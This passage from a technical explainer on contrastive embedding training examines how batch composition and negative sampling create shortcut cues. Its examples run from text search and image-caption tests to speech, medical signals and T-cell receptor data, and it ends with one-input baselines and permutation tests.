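Nussbaum and colleagues drew each batch from a single dataset to prevent shortcuts, both in pretraining and in the later fine-tuning on labelled data. Tsukagoshi and Sasano did the same for the same reason, and credited the idea to two earlier encoders, GTE and InstructOR. They also noted that texts from one dataset tend to have similar lengths, which reduces the computation wasted on padding short texts to match long ones.

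Drawing each batch from a single source only removes cues that are constant across the whole dataset. A collection of questions from many websites may be stored as one dataset, and a batch drawn from it still mixes the sites. If the cooking, programming, legal and gardening questions in the earlier example were in one file, single-source batches would not remove the shortcut.

### The Arctic-Embed ablation

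Merrick and colleagues tested the method by training the same model with and without it. They measured the results with nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which rewards a search system for placing relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. If $r_i$ is 1 when the result at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

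where $Z$ is the value of the sum for the best possible ranking. Some datasets grade relevance more finely, in which case $r_i$ depends on the grade. With one relevant document, the score is 1 if it comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.29 if it comes tenth and 0 if it comes any lower. With two relevant documents at ranks 1 and 4, the sum is 1.43 and the best possible sum is 1.63, so the score is 0.88. Papers usually average the scores over all queries and multiply by 100.

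The table gives the averages on the retrieval part of MTEB, a standard benchmark for text encoders.

| Batches | Pairs per batch | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-source | 16,384 | 46.97 |
| Mixed | 16,384 | 43.74 |
| Single-source | 4,096 | 45.36 |

Mixing the sources lowered the score by 3.23 points, the largest effect of the five changes that Merrick and colleagues tried. Reducing the batch to a quarter of its size lowered the score by 1.61 points, and halving the maximum document length lowered it by 1.44. The other two changes, to the training data and the starting weights, each lowered it by less than half a point. The small single-source batches also scored higher than the large mixed ones, even though the mixed run used four times as much data and computation.

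Merrick and colleagues also plotted scores on SciDocs, a collection of scientific papers, over the course of training. The mixed run improved sharply at first but soon levelled off, and the small single-source run overtook it.

Merrick and colleagues report one run per setting, so the table doesn't show how much the scores would vary by chance. A gap of more than three points, averaged over 15 datasets, is unlikely to be only noise, though it may still change in later training. They fine-tuned three of their pretrained models on labelled data, but not the one trained on mixed batches. Two of those three differed only in their pretraining data, and the gap between them grew from 0.42 points to 1.69 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning could equally narrow a gap, particularly as theirs used ten chosen negatives for each query and no in-batch negatives.

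### A removed shortcut or harder negatives

Single-source batches may produce the gain by removing a shortcut, as Nussbaum and colleagues intended, or by providing harder negatives. A question about tax law is harder to tell apart from another question about tax law than from a recipe, so a batch of similar texts trains the encoder to make finer distinctions.

Merrick (2024), in *Embedding and Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining*, argued for the second explanation. A negative's influence on training is proportional to its softmax probability. At his temperature of 0.02, a negative with a similarity 0.3 below the positive's gets e⁻¹⁵, or about 0.0000003, times the positive's probability. If a batch of 16,384 drew equally from four sources and all the negatives from other sources were this easy, those 12,288 negatives together would have 0.4% of the positive's probability,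 and the encoder would learn almost nothing from them.

The explanations overlap, since negatives from other sources may be easy because the encoder has learned to recognise the source. They differ on whether this does any harm beyond wasting comparisons. If it doesn't, a mixed batch works like a smaller single-source batch. If it does, the encoder also has to keep vectors from different sources apart, since the loss would rise if they moved together, and this leaves less capacity to represent content. The table shows where the predictions differ.

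| Change to the training | If the shortcut does the harm | If easy negatives do the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Give all sources the same format, but keep the batches mixed | Scores rise | Little change |
| Keep the batches mixed, but leave other sources out of each anchor's loss | Scores rise | Little change |
| Enlarge the mixed batch until each anchor has as many negatives from its own source | A gap remains | The gap closes |
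| Group similar items within one uniform source | Little change | Scores rise |

The Arctic-Embed ablation can't show whether single-source batches help by removing the source cue or by making the negatives harder, because they do both at once. Both explanations predict a higher benchmark score, since each test is a search within one collection, where recognising the source is useless and fine distinctions are valuable. Both also fit the early plateau of the mixed run, because the encoder could have stopped improving once it had learned to use the source cue or once it had run out of difficult negatives.

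The comparison between batch sizes slightly favours the shortcut explanation, but only if the web search data, which made up 71% of the total, was a single source. In that case, each web search anchor had about 11,600 same-source negatives in a mixed batch, against 4,095 in the small single-source batches. The mixed run therefore had more of these hard negatives for most of the data, yet produced the worse model. However, it had fewer of them for the smaller datasets.

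### Clusters within one source

Merrick's own experiment corresponds to the last row of the table. He used about half a million pairs from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and passages that answer them, so there was only one dataset to recognise. His method has four steps:

1. Compute a vector for every passage with an encoder that is already trained.
2. Divide the vectors into ten clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points.
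3. Treat each cluster as if it were a separate source.
4. Fill each batch from a single cluster.

He also clustered the queries instead of the passages. The clusters had recognisable themes, such as prices or medical terms. Training loss was much higher than with random batches, which confirms that the negatives were harder.

| Batches | MS MARCO | Average of 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.86 | 39.23 |
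| From one cluster of passages | 33.58 | 39.50 |
| From one cluster of queries | 33.48 | 39.28 |

Harder negatives helped a little when the source was constant. Clustering the passages improved the score on 11 of the 15 datasets, but lowered it from 57.70 to 55.75 on SciFact, which tests searches for evidence about scientific claims. The average gain of 0.27 points is less than a tenth of the gain from single-source batches in Arctic-Embed. Removing the source cue may account for most of that larger gain, or half a million pairs may be too few for clustering to work well. Merrick reports informally that, with more than 100 million pairs and hundreds of clusters, scores rose from about 47 to about 48.

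Merrick offers a geometric reason why clustering should produce hard negatives. If a query is close to its passage, and that passage is close to another in the same cluster, the query can't be very far from the other passage. But the guarantee is weak unless the clusters are tight. If a query has a similarity of 0.8 with its passage, and the two passages have a similarity of 0.9, the query's similarity with the second passage must be at least 0.46. If the passages' similarity is only 0.4, the query's similarity with the second could be as low as −0.23. The average similarity within Merrick's passage clusters ranged from 0.26 to 0.49, and two of the ten clusters were looser than the dataset as a whole. He accepts that the argument doesn't guarantee that every negative is hard, and describes his explanation as inconclusive.

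### Leaving other tasks out of the loss

*CIM-Embed* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a setup close to the one in the second row of the table of predictions, where the batch stays mixed but each anchor's loss is limited to its own source. The model computes a vector for each product from its picture, description and an instruction such as "group by colour". A clustering algorithm then sorts the products into groups. In training, products that belong together under an instruction are positives, so an anchor can have several.

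Each batch held 20 items from one or more tasks. A batch might contain two groups of four from one task and three groups of four from another. An anchor from the first task then has three positives and four negatives from its own task. Xu and colleagues trained one model on those comparisons alone and another that also used the other task's 12 items as negatives. They scored the resulting clusters with V-measure, which is 100 when the clusters exactly match the true groups.

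| Negatives | Clustering within each task | Clustering all tasks together | Clustering by product category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task only | 95.01 | 91.85 | 75.46 |
| Same task and other tasks | 94.68 | 93.86 | 85.02 |
| Starting model, before this training | 50.89 | 59.21 | 89.32 |

The instruction is part of the input, so the encoder could reject every negative from another task from the instruction alone. Yet including those negatives lowered the within-task score by only 0.33 points. This is probably because the instruction doesn't help reject negatives from the anchor's own task, so the encoder still has to learn the products' attributes.

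The difference is in the direction the shortcut explanation predicts, but it is too small to be strong evidence. Some batches contained only one task, and for those the two losses are identical. Xu and colleagues also used the evaluation labels to choose the clustering algorithm's settings, though the model trained on same-task negatives still scored 95.15 when they chose the settings on other product categories. A comparison using large datasets in different formats would better test what happened in Arctic-Embed.

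### Task-aware batches and hard batches

Developers of encoders for both images and text often call single-source batching "task-aware batching". Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give both explanations for it in *MoCa*. They point out that a photograph of a puppy is trivially easy to tell from a screenshot of a scientific paper, so mixing the two wastes negatives. They also write that task-aware batches help prevent overfitting to task-specific patterns.

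When Chen and colleagues removed task-aware batches from their model, its score fell from 67.5 to 67.2 on MMEB, a benchmark of 36 tasks with images and text, and from 59.8 to 58.8 on ViDoRe-v2, which tests searches for document pages. These effects are much smaller than the one in Arctic-Embed, perhaps because every anchor had two hard negatives of its own, so even a mixed batch contained some difficult comparisons. If those negatives came from the anchor's own dataset, they would also have made the source cue less useful, so this result doesn't separate the explanations either. The one-point drop on ViDoRe-v2 is hard to interpret because the larger version of the model, with 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, also scored 58.8.

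If harder negatives alone explained the gain, other ways of building difficult batches should help too. In *What Really Works for Universal Multi-Modal Embeddings?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared several methods that group items by how hard they are to distinguish, regardless of dataset. They used the same model, data and amount of training for each method.

| Method | MMEB score |
|---|---|
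| Baseline | 65.1 |
| FALCON, hard batches only | 64.8 |
| HOBIT, hard batches only | 65.3 |
| B3, hard batches with hard-negative mining and false-negative filtering | 69.0 |
| B3 with random batches | 67.9 |

Hard batches alone made almost no difference. Across two other starting models, HOBIT gained 0.3 points with one and lost 0.5 with the other. Hard batches helped in B3, which also chose difficult negatives for individual anchors and removed those that were probably correct answers. Replacing the hard batches with random ones reduced B3's total gain of 3.9 points by 1.1.

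Li and colleagues also had a language model classify the errors. FALCON reduced the share of clearly irrelevant top results from 6.85% to 5.97%, but increased the share of plausible wrong ones from 17.19% to 18.14%. You would expect training on hard negatives to do the opposite. These results count against the idea that a harder batch is always better, which makes the shortcut explanation somewhat more plausible. But they don't test single-source batches, and the methods may have failed because the hardest negatives included too many correct answers.

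### Negatives from the same speaker

A speaker's voice can provide a pairing shortcut, just as a dataset's format can. The two results described earlier, with mixed-speaker and same-speaker negatives, come from a larger comparison by van den Oord and colleagues.

| Source of the negatives | Accuracy on speech sounds |
|---|---|
| Mixed speakers, other recordings only | 57.3% |
| Same speaker, other recordings only | 64.6% |
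| Mixed speakers, including the current recording | 64.6% |
| Same speaker, including the current recording | 65.5% |
| Current recording only | 65.2% |

The first row is an extreme case of a mixed batch. Each processor drew its negatives from eight short stretches of audio, taken from a collection with 251 speakers. If all speakers were equally common, there would be about a 97% chance that the speaker in one stretch appeared in none of the other seven. An encoder that recognised only the voice could then identify the right continuation almost every time.

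Allowing negatives from the current recording removed most of the problem, even when the other negatives still came from mixed speakers. Each stretch produced 128 vectors, one for every 10 milliseconds, so the model could no longer use the voice to pick out the partner from other moments in the same recording. Drawing all the negatives from the same speaker then added only 0.9 points. So a batch may not need to be completely uniform, as long as every anchor has enough negatives that share its cue.

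In the last row, all the negatives come from one recording, so the microphone and the room are constant too. The result is slightly better than the second row and slightly worse than the fourth, so there is little sign that the microphone or room mattered once the speaker was constant. As in Arctic-Embed, negatives from the same speaker are also harder, and the comparison can't separate the effect of harder negatives from that of removing the voice cue.

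### Negatives from the same patient or session

Recordings of the heart or brain have the same structure, with a positive pair typically being two segments of one patient's recording. The shape of the heartbeat, the thickness of the skull and the position of the electrodes all affect the signal and change little between segments. If a batch held 256 pairs from 32 patients, eight from each, recognising the patient would lower the loss from 5.55 nats to 2.08. If every pair came from a different patient, recognising the patient would lower the loss to zero.

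Subject-specific negatives are segments from the anchor's own patient, and they remove this cue just as same-speaker negatives do. But electrode placement varies between sessions, so if the positive comes from the anchor's session and the negatives come from other days, the encoder can still match segments by session. Only negatives from the same session hold both the patient and the electrode placement constant.

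Subject-specific negatives also discourage the encoder from representing anything else that stays the same during the recording, which may include the diagnosis. If a patient has a chronic heart condition, every segment shows signs of it, so those signs don't help the encoder pick out a segment's partner from the patient's other segments. These negatives are therefore better suited to detecting things that change within a recording, such as stages of sleep or the start of a seizure, than to telling healthy patients from ill ones.

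### More false negatives

Narrow batches contain more false negatives, because another text that correctly answers a question is most likely to be in the same dataset as the question. If a source makes up a share $p$ of the training data, a single-source batch contains about $1/p$ times as many false negatives for its anchors as a mixed batch of the same size.

Suppose a source has 3 million pairs, or about 1% of the Arctic-Embed data, and each question in it has 100 other valid answers. A mixed batch of 16,384 would contain a negligible 0.005 of those answers on average, while a single-source batch would contain about 0.5. If all the valid answers lay in one cluster with a tenth of the source's pairs, a batch from that cluster would contain about 5, and each would be treated as a negative. The loss for a question with five such false negatives can't fall below ln 6, or 1.79 nats, unless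 the encoder learns to rank one valid answer above the others arbitrarily.

Unlabelled correct answers seem to be common in the benchmarks. Li and colleagues used a language model to judge the baseline's top results, and it classed 8.2% of them as valid matches that the datasets didn't list as correct. Training an encoder on such data will sometimes push valid matches apart, and this happens more often when batches contain similar items.

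Exact duplicates are the easiest false negatives to remove. Tsukagoshi and Sasano deleted repeated sentences within each batch before training, and Merrick and colleagues removed repeated documents. Paraphrases and alternative answers are harder to find, because a candidate very similar to the positive may be either a false negative or a valuable hard negative. In Li and colleagues' comparison, two methods that only reduced the influence of likely false negatives scored 64.3 and 65.0, slightly below the baseline of 65.1. Within B3, filtering raised the score from 68.4 to 69.0, with other methods supplying hard negatives to replace the ones it removed.

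### When the source is worth knowing

When each training batch comes from a single dataset, the encoder never has to tell a text in one dataset from a text in another. This is harmless if users search one collection at a time. It could be a problem if they search legal documents, news and forum posts together, because the kind of document may matter to them and nothing in training has made similarity scores from different sources comparable.

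The *CIM-Embed* results show this drawback. The model trained only on same-task negatives was the best at grouping products within a task. When all the tasks were clustered together, it did worse than the model that also compared items across tasks. Its score for grouping products by category fell from 89.32 before training to 75.46, while the other model scored 85.02.

A separate training task can restore the lost information. Xu and colleagues first trained a model to group products by category, then trained it on the instructions mixed with some of the earlier examples. With only same-task negatives, this model scored 96.96 on categories and 94.23 within tasks, so it recovered the category information and lost less than one point on the original task.

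## Cues in a single item, and how negatives are made

An encoder benefits from recognising a website or a speaker only if it uses both items, because the format of the question has to predict the format of the answer. Other cues are present in one item alone. If every wrong answer in a batch contained a spelling mistake and no right answer did, an encoder could identify the right answers without using the questions. Whether such a cue can lower the loss depends on where the negatives come from.

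### Why a score that ignores the anchor can't beat chance

In a plain batch with $N$ anchors and $N$ candidates, the loss compares every anchor with the same $N$ candidates, and each candidate is the positive for exactly one anchor. Suppose the score depends only on the candidate, so that $s_{ij} = b_j$. For example, the encoder might give long answers higher scores.

Every row of scores is then identical, and the softmax gives candidate $j$ the same probability $p_j$ in every row. Since each candidate is the right answer in one row, the average loss is

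$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ln p_j$$

The probabilities sum to one, so their ordinary average is $1/N$. Their geometric mean can't exceed that average:

$$\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{N} p_j\Big)^{1/N} \leq \frac{1}{N}$$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides gives $\mathcal{L} \geq \ln N$. An anchor-blind encoder reaches this minimum only when all the probabilities are equal.

If an encoder always gave "Seven minutes" a probability of 0.7 and the other answers 0.1 each, its loss in the batch of four questions would be 0.36 nats for the question about eggs and 2.30 for each of the others. The average of 1.82 is worse than the 1.39 from guessing. The result also holds for CLIP's loss, which is computed down the columns as well. A score that depends only on the candidate is constant within each column, so the loss in that direction is exactly ln N.

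The proof fails if some candidates are right more often than others. Suppose the answers to four questions are "Yes", "Yes", "No" and "Seven minutes", and the training program merges the duplicates into three candidates. An encoder can then use how often each answer occurs among the positives as a cue. If it always gives "Yes" a probability of one half and the others a quarter each, its average loss is 1.04 nats, which is below ln 3, or 1.10.

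### Negatives that are never positives

The proof also fails if the batch contains extra negatives that are never the positive for any anchor. With $K$ extras, the chance-level loss rises to $\ln(N+K)$. An encoder that recognises the extras can give them a probability of almost zero and bring the loss back to $\ln N$, which saves

$$\ln(N+K) - \ln N = \ln\Big(1 + \frac{K}{N}\Big)$$

With 256 ordinary candidates and 256 recognisable extra negatives, an encoder can lower the loss from 6.24 to 5.55 nats by rejecting the extras, without matching any pairs. The reduction is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Rejecting the extras can't bring the loss below ln N, where N is the number of ordinary candidates, because the extras only add to the denominator of the softmax.

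| Ordinary candidates | Recognisable extras | Chance-level loss | Loss from spotting the extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 5.55 | 5.55 |
| 256 | 256 | 6.24 | 5.55 |
| 16 | 3 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.39 | 0 |

In the last row, the true partner is the only ordinary candidate, so recognising the extras solves the whole task.

### Generated negatives in text search

The last two rows resemble training data that Zhang and colleagues used to study wrong answers written by a language model. In their analysis, each query had one right document, three generated negatives and fifteen mined negatives, which were real documents that a keyword search had ranked highly. The table gives nDCG@10 on four search benchmarks.

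| Negatives in training | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | NQ | TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined | 68.82 | 55.88 | 77.15 | 56.75 |
| Generated | 0.00 | 6.82 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Both | 69.31 | 55.39 | 74.33 | 53.16 |
| Both, with two remedies | 71.78 | 57.23 | 78.17 | 59.02 |

Models trained only on generated negatives could hardly search. This would happen if they had learned to tell real documents from generated ones, since a search collection contains only real documents. Adding generated negatives to mined ones did much less damage but still lowered the score on three of the four benchmarks.

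Zhang and colleagues also tracked the mixed training over time. At first, a generated negative had about 1.3 times the softmax probability of a mined one. By the end, it had less than 1/200 of a mined negative's probability, while the mined negatives were still difficult. This is part of their evidence for the style shortcut.

Some of the generated texts may have been easy to reject because they were off topic, which is a valid reason to reject them. About 24% of the generated texts formed clusters containing no other kind of document, and these were more often vague or off topic than the rest. A classifier that reads documents without queries could help test for a shortcut. If it still picked out generated texts that were specific and on topic, that would suggest the texts carry a cue unrelated to relevance.

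Their claim that generated negatives misdirect training is less convincing. They report that the gradients from these negatives stayed as large as those from mined ones. But the loss scales each negative's gradient by its probability, so it is hard to see how negatives with almost zero probability could produce gradients that large.

The first remedy was to have the language model write negatives that violate one specific requirement of the query. The second was to spread out the similarities of generated negatives during training so that they overlapped more with those of mined negatives. The table's last row combines both remedies, so the gain could come from better negatives as well as from a weaker style cue.

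Extra negatives can also do harm when they resemble the right answer. In *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) trained CLIP models with 64 extra negatives per anchor, made by combining or perturbing existing vectors. They measured how accurately each model labelled ImageNet photographs.

| Extra negatives | Temperature | Accuracy |
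|---|---|---|
| None | Learned | 10.4% |
| Six recipes, some blending image and text vectors | Learned | 7.6% |
| The same recipes within one medium, some using the right answer | Learned | 8.7% |
| Two recipes using only wrong answers | Learned | 10.0% |
| None | Fixed | 10.1% |
| Two recipes using only wrong answers | Fixed | 11.0% |

CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions, so a negative made by blending the two can land in the gap between them, where the model can easily recognise it. But Giakoumoglou and colleagues found a larger problem with blends that were too close to the right answer, which the loss then pushed away. A drop in accuracy after adding negatives therefore does not by itself show that the model has found a shortcut.

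### Text-only models on composition tests

Tests can contain negative-only items too. In a composition test, a model must choose which of two captions fits an image: a true one, such as "a dog chasing a cat", or an altered one, such as "a cat chasing a dog". The altered captions are not the right answer for any image. Early tests made them by replacing, swapping or shuffling words according to fixed rules, which often produced nonsense like "The grass is eating the horse".

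Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, measured how well the correct caption can be identified from the text alone. They used two text-only models, one that scores plausibility and one that scores grammar, and took the caption each model scored higher as its choice. They compared the results with those of 17 CLIP models, which were also given the images.

| Test | Better text-only model | Best CLIP model |
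|---|---|---|
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8% | 32.7% |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| ARO, word order in COCO captions | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7% | 77.0% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5% | 87.9% |

A text-only model came first on nine of the ten tests they tried, the exception being the last row.

Their replacement test, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 examples. ChatGPT wrote the false captions, with instructions to keep them sensible and grammatical, and people removed any that fit the image. To balance the set, Hsieh and colleagues calculated how much higher each true caption scored than its false one on plausibility and on grammar. They kept equal numbers of examples with opposite margins, so a caption's score no longer indicated whether it was true. The two text-only models fell to between 49% and 50% on every part of the test. The best CLIP models reached 96.9%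 when the false caption replaced an object, but only 67.5% when it swapped two objects. People scored 99% or more on both.

SugarCrepe also changed the assessment of a popular training method, used in NegCLIP, that adds altered captions to each batch as extra negatives. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with and without these negatives, then tested both versions on captions altered by the same rules as the training negatives and on the nearest equivalent in SugarCrepe.

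| Alteration used in training | Same rules, without → with | SugarCrepe, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words | 77.1% → 94.5% | 84.8% → 88.3% |
| Swapping words | 68.8% → 94.5% | 70.8% → 76.2% |
| Adding "no" or "not" | 61.2% → 99.5% | 85.6% → 85.8% |

The last row looks very much like a single-item cue. Training with negated captions made the model almost perfect at rejecting them, but changed its scores on the other rule-based tests by no more than 1.3 points. If a batch has one negated caption for each of its 256 real ones, penalizing the word "not" lowers the loss for matching an image to its caption by 0.69 nats. Models trained on captions with replaced or swapped words made small gains on SugarCrepe, so they probably learned something about composition as well.

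Balancing against two models didn't remove every cue, however. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, trained a captioning model and gave it SugarCrepe's captions without the images. It averaged 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for a CLIP model given both captions and images. The captioning model had extra training on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's true captions, but a version without that training still averaged 79.0%.

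They also tested close relatives of the grammar checker that Hsieh and colleagues had used for balancing. The checker averaged 52.7%, but two models from the same family averaged 67.8% and 68.5%. People had written the true captions and ChatGPT had written the false ones, and balancing hid only the differences that the two models used for it could detect. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking both kinds of caption from the same source.

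Among newer tests, *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) balances its captions against three text-only models, but a different text-only model might still tell the true captions from the false ones. *Auto-Comp* (2026) swaps words within captions that have a controlled structure, so the true and false versions have the same length.

*CompoSET* (2026) changes the image instead of the caption. NegCLIP, which is trained to reject altered captions, scored 7.0% on it, slightly below the 7.8% of a CLIP model without that training. The two models differ in other ways, but the result gives no sign that the training helps with altered images.

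### Letting every item serve in both roles

Another solution is to make each altered item the right answer for another example. Winoground, a small hand-built test, groups two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order. Each caption is right for one image and wrong for the other. A text-only model chooses the same caption for both images, so it gets exactly one right, however good it is at recognising odd sentences.

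Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RePair*, used a similar arrangement for training. Their method starts from a CLIP model's own mistakes:

1. Take a true image-caption pair.
2. Find a wrong image that the model ranks highly for the caption, and a wrong caption that it ranks highly for the image.
3. Give the wrong image a caption that fits it, and the wrong caption an image that fits it. These come from the dataset or from an AI model that edits an existing caption or image.
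4. Arrange the three images and three captions in a grid, with the matching pairs on the diagonal.

Each item now appears in one positive pair and two negative pairs, so favoring certain captions or images can't by itself bring the grid's loss below ln 3 (1.10 nats).

The grid doesn't exclude cues that involve both items. If both partners in step 3 came from editing, the grid would contain one edited image and one edited caption, which would never belong together. An encoder that recognised only editing could then lower the loss to 0.92 nats.

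Liu and colleagues measured how often the right caption or image came first in searches of COCO photographs. They also trained versions with parts of the method removed.

| Training | Right caption first | Right image first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 60.54% | 44.15% |
| Mistakes used as negatives, without editing | 60.83% | 44.20% |
| New items mixed into the main batch instead of grids | 61.42% | 44.36% |
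| Grids without the added positives | 61.64% | 44.92% |
| Full method | 62.64% | 46.11% |

Using the new items as positives too raised scores by about one point in each direction. This could be because it removed a cue or because it gave the model more true pairs to learn from. The searches can't show which, because all the candidates were real images and captions.

In the same comparison, other methods that added only negatives had very different effects. Captions altered in the style of SugarCrepe raised the share of searches that ranked the right caption first, to 61.92%, while TripletCLIP, which generates both false captions and false images, lowered it to 56.06%. Negative-only items make a shortcut possible, but the damage depends on how recognisable they are and what else the model learns from them.

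Bukey, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Local Multimodal Music Alignment from Global Supervision*, compared the two roles more directly. They trained a model to match images of sheet music with recordings. To make altered pairs, they changed the pitch of about 15% of the notes in a score, then produced a new image and a new recording from the altered score. In one version of the training, the new image and recording served only as negatives, and in the other they also counted as a true pair, since they match each other.

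The table shows how often the model found the right place in the score for a moment of audio and how often it ranked the right recording first for an image. Each same-piece batch contained excerpts from a single piece of music.

| Batches | Altered pairs | Right place in the score | Right recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | 24% | 72% |
| Random | Negatives only | 26% | 68% |
| Random | Also positives | 17% | 67% |
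| Same piece | None | 21% | 76% |
| Same piece | Negatives only | 27% | 71% |
| Same piece | Also positives | 30% | 72% |

Using the altered pairs in both roles improved alignment in same-piece batches, made it much worse in random ones, and made almost no difference to finding recordings. These results show little sign that negative-only items did special harm, perhaps because the same software produced the original and altered music, so only the unusual notes distinguished the altered versions.

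The two versions also differed in how many positive pairs the model saw. Bukey and colleagues kept the amount of data constant by replacing half the original pairs with altered ones, so using the altered pairs only as negatives halved the number of positives. They suggest that the loss of variety explains why altered pairs sometimes made results worse.

### Re-matched pairs in T-cell receptor data

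A version of this problem is well documented in immunology. T cells recognise infected or cancerous cells through receptors that bind to short protein fragments called epitopes. Researchers want to predict whether a receptor and an epitope will bind from their sequences. Databases record many pairs that bind but very few that don't, so researchers have to construct the negatives. The models usually classify pairs as binding or not, without a contrastive loss, but the choice of negatives raises the same issue.

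One way to make negatives is to re-match the known pairs, giving each receptor another receptor's epitope. The alternative is to combine the known epitopes with receptors from a background dataset, such as a general survey of people's blood. These background receptors never appear in a positive pair and usually come from different laboratories and groups of people, so a model can learn to recognise where a receptor came from.

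Dens, Laukens and colleagues (2023), in *The pitfalls of negative data bias for the T-cell epitope specificity challenge*, examined PanPep, a model trained with background negatives. They measured its performance by AUC, for which guessing gives 50%.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original result for new epitopes, background negatives | 70.8% |
| Re-matched negatives, mostly familiar epitopes | 54.1% |
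| Re-matched negatives, new epitopes only | 49.2% |

The middle test should have been easy, because 57.7% of its positive pairs were in PanPep's training data. The last test used the positive pairs from PanPep's own evaluation on new epitopes and changed only the negatives. When the positive and negative pairs contained the same receptors, the model's apparent ability disappeared.

Dens and colleagues also describe two earlier findings that suggest the cue comes from the receptors. In one study, a model did better than chance on decoy data in which no real binding was possible, provided the negatives came from a background dataset. In another, models made their predictions from the receptor alone.

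Re-matching has its own biases. Some receptors bind to several epitopes, so a few of the pairs labelled negative will bind. The paper on *TSpred*, another binding predictor, points out that re-matching must also be done separately within the training and test data. Otherwise a receptor from a positive training pair can appear in a negative test pair, and having seen it before may affect the model's prediction.

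Gfeller, Racle and Roessner (2026) warn in *Modeling TCR‐Epitope Recognition Specificity* that receptors for different epitopes often come from different studies. A model could then reject a re-matched pair because the receptor has the hallmarks of one study and the epitope belongs to another. This is the same kind of shortcut as the website one, and re-matching makes it possible.

Re-matching can also leave a cue when one item occurs in many pairs. Suppose 90 receptors bind to epitope A and 10 to epitope B. To make negatives, re-matching has to pair the first 90 with B and the other 10 with A. A model that predicts binding for every pair with A and no binding for every pair with B will be right 90% of the time without using the receptors. If each receptor has one known epitope, re-matching can give every epitope as many negatives as positives only if no epitope accounts for more than half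 the pairs.

Even when such a balance is possible, random sampling may not achieve it. If negatives include every epitope equally often, a common epitope will be much more frequent among the positives than among the negatives, and a model can use its name alone to predict that a pair binds. Chen, Giuliano and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *DUET* that their main test has this limitation. They drew negatives at random from all possible pairs, which doesn't preserve how often each receptor or epitope occurs among the positives. Their model reached an AUC of 93.7% on data from IEDB, a public database, and some of that performance could come from differences in how common the epitopes are.

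They also tested the model with negatives that keep each positive pair's receptor and draw a new epitope according to how often it occurs in known pairs. Common epitopes are then common among the negatives too, so the epitope alone is less useful for telling positives from negatives. A lower score on this test couldn't be attributed to the weaker frequency cue alone, though, because these negatives may also include more unrecorded true pairs.

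### One-input baselines

The text-only captioner and the receptor-only predictors are one-input baselines, which predict the answer from only one item of each pair. They are the natural check for a cue in a single item. You train the baseline on the same examples as the full model, with the same negatives, and test it on held-out pairs. It is worth training one for each side, since the cue may be in the receptor or the epitope. If a baseline does reliably better than chance, the item it uses contains some information about the answer.

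A baseline at chance is weaker evidence, because it may be too simple to find the cue, as SugarCrepe's two text-only models were. It will also miss any cue that requires both items. In the batch drawn from four websites, an answer's format helps identify the right answer only when compared with the question's format.

A high score without the image doesn't prove that the full model uses the cue either. In one part of SugarCrepe, the false caption adds a detail to the true one, such as an extra colour. Udandarao and colleagues' captioning model chose the right caption 99.3% of the time without the image. The CLIP model scored 68.2%, far lower than it should have scored if it relied on the same cue.

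The ln N result suggests why it wasn't. CLIP's training batches contained only real captions, each the positive for one image, so the loss never rewarded a preference for some captions over others. NegCLIP's training did reward such a preference, and the model trained on negated captions seems to have learned it. Finding out what a particular model relies on requires testing that model, for example by giving it an unrelated image and checking whether it still prefers the same caption.

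## Permuted-pair controls and what each one tests

Permuted-pair controls can detect cues that involve both items, which one-input baselines miss. But re-matching the items at random breaks only some of the links between them, so a control that exposes one cue can miss another.

We can treat each control as a test of a null hypothesis, the assumption that a certain kind of link makes no difference. The table compares four controls.

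| Control | What it breaks | What it leaves intact | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-match a trained model's vectors across the whole test set | Every link between partners | Each set of vectors on its own | Partners' vectors have something in common, possibly a cue |
| Re-match them only within groups | Links between individual partners | Anything shared by the whole group | Partners have something in common beyond their group |
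| Retrain on random pairs and test on new random pairs | Every real relation between partners | The training and testing procedure | The procedure gives the partner away |
| Retrain with a rising share of re-matched pairs | A chosen share of the true pairs | The remaining true pairs | The result depends on having true pairs |

### The permutation test and its p-value

Suppose a model picks the right answer for 8 of 256 questions. A permutation test shows whether this is more than luck:

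1. Count the model's correct choices on the true pairs.
2. Re-match the answers at random, without changing any vectors, and count again.
3. Repeat the second step B times. Let b be the number of re-matchings that score at least as well as the true pairs.
4. Compute the p-value, (b + 1)/(B + 1).

The test relies on exchangeability, which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* states as a formal assumption. If the null hypothesis is true, re-matching the items must leave the probability of the data unchanged. The true matching would then be like any other random draw. Its score would have at most a 5% chance of ranking in the top 5% of all B + 1 scores, and so of giving a p-value of 0.05 or less.

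The added ones in the formula count the true matching. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that omitting them usually makes the p-value too small by about 1/B. Omitting them can also produce a p-value of exactly zero, which is impossible if you try every matching, because the true one is among them. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out that the formula becomes a simple proportion if you add the true matching to the random ones.

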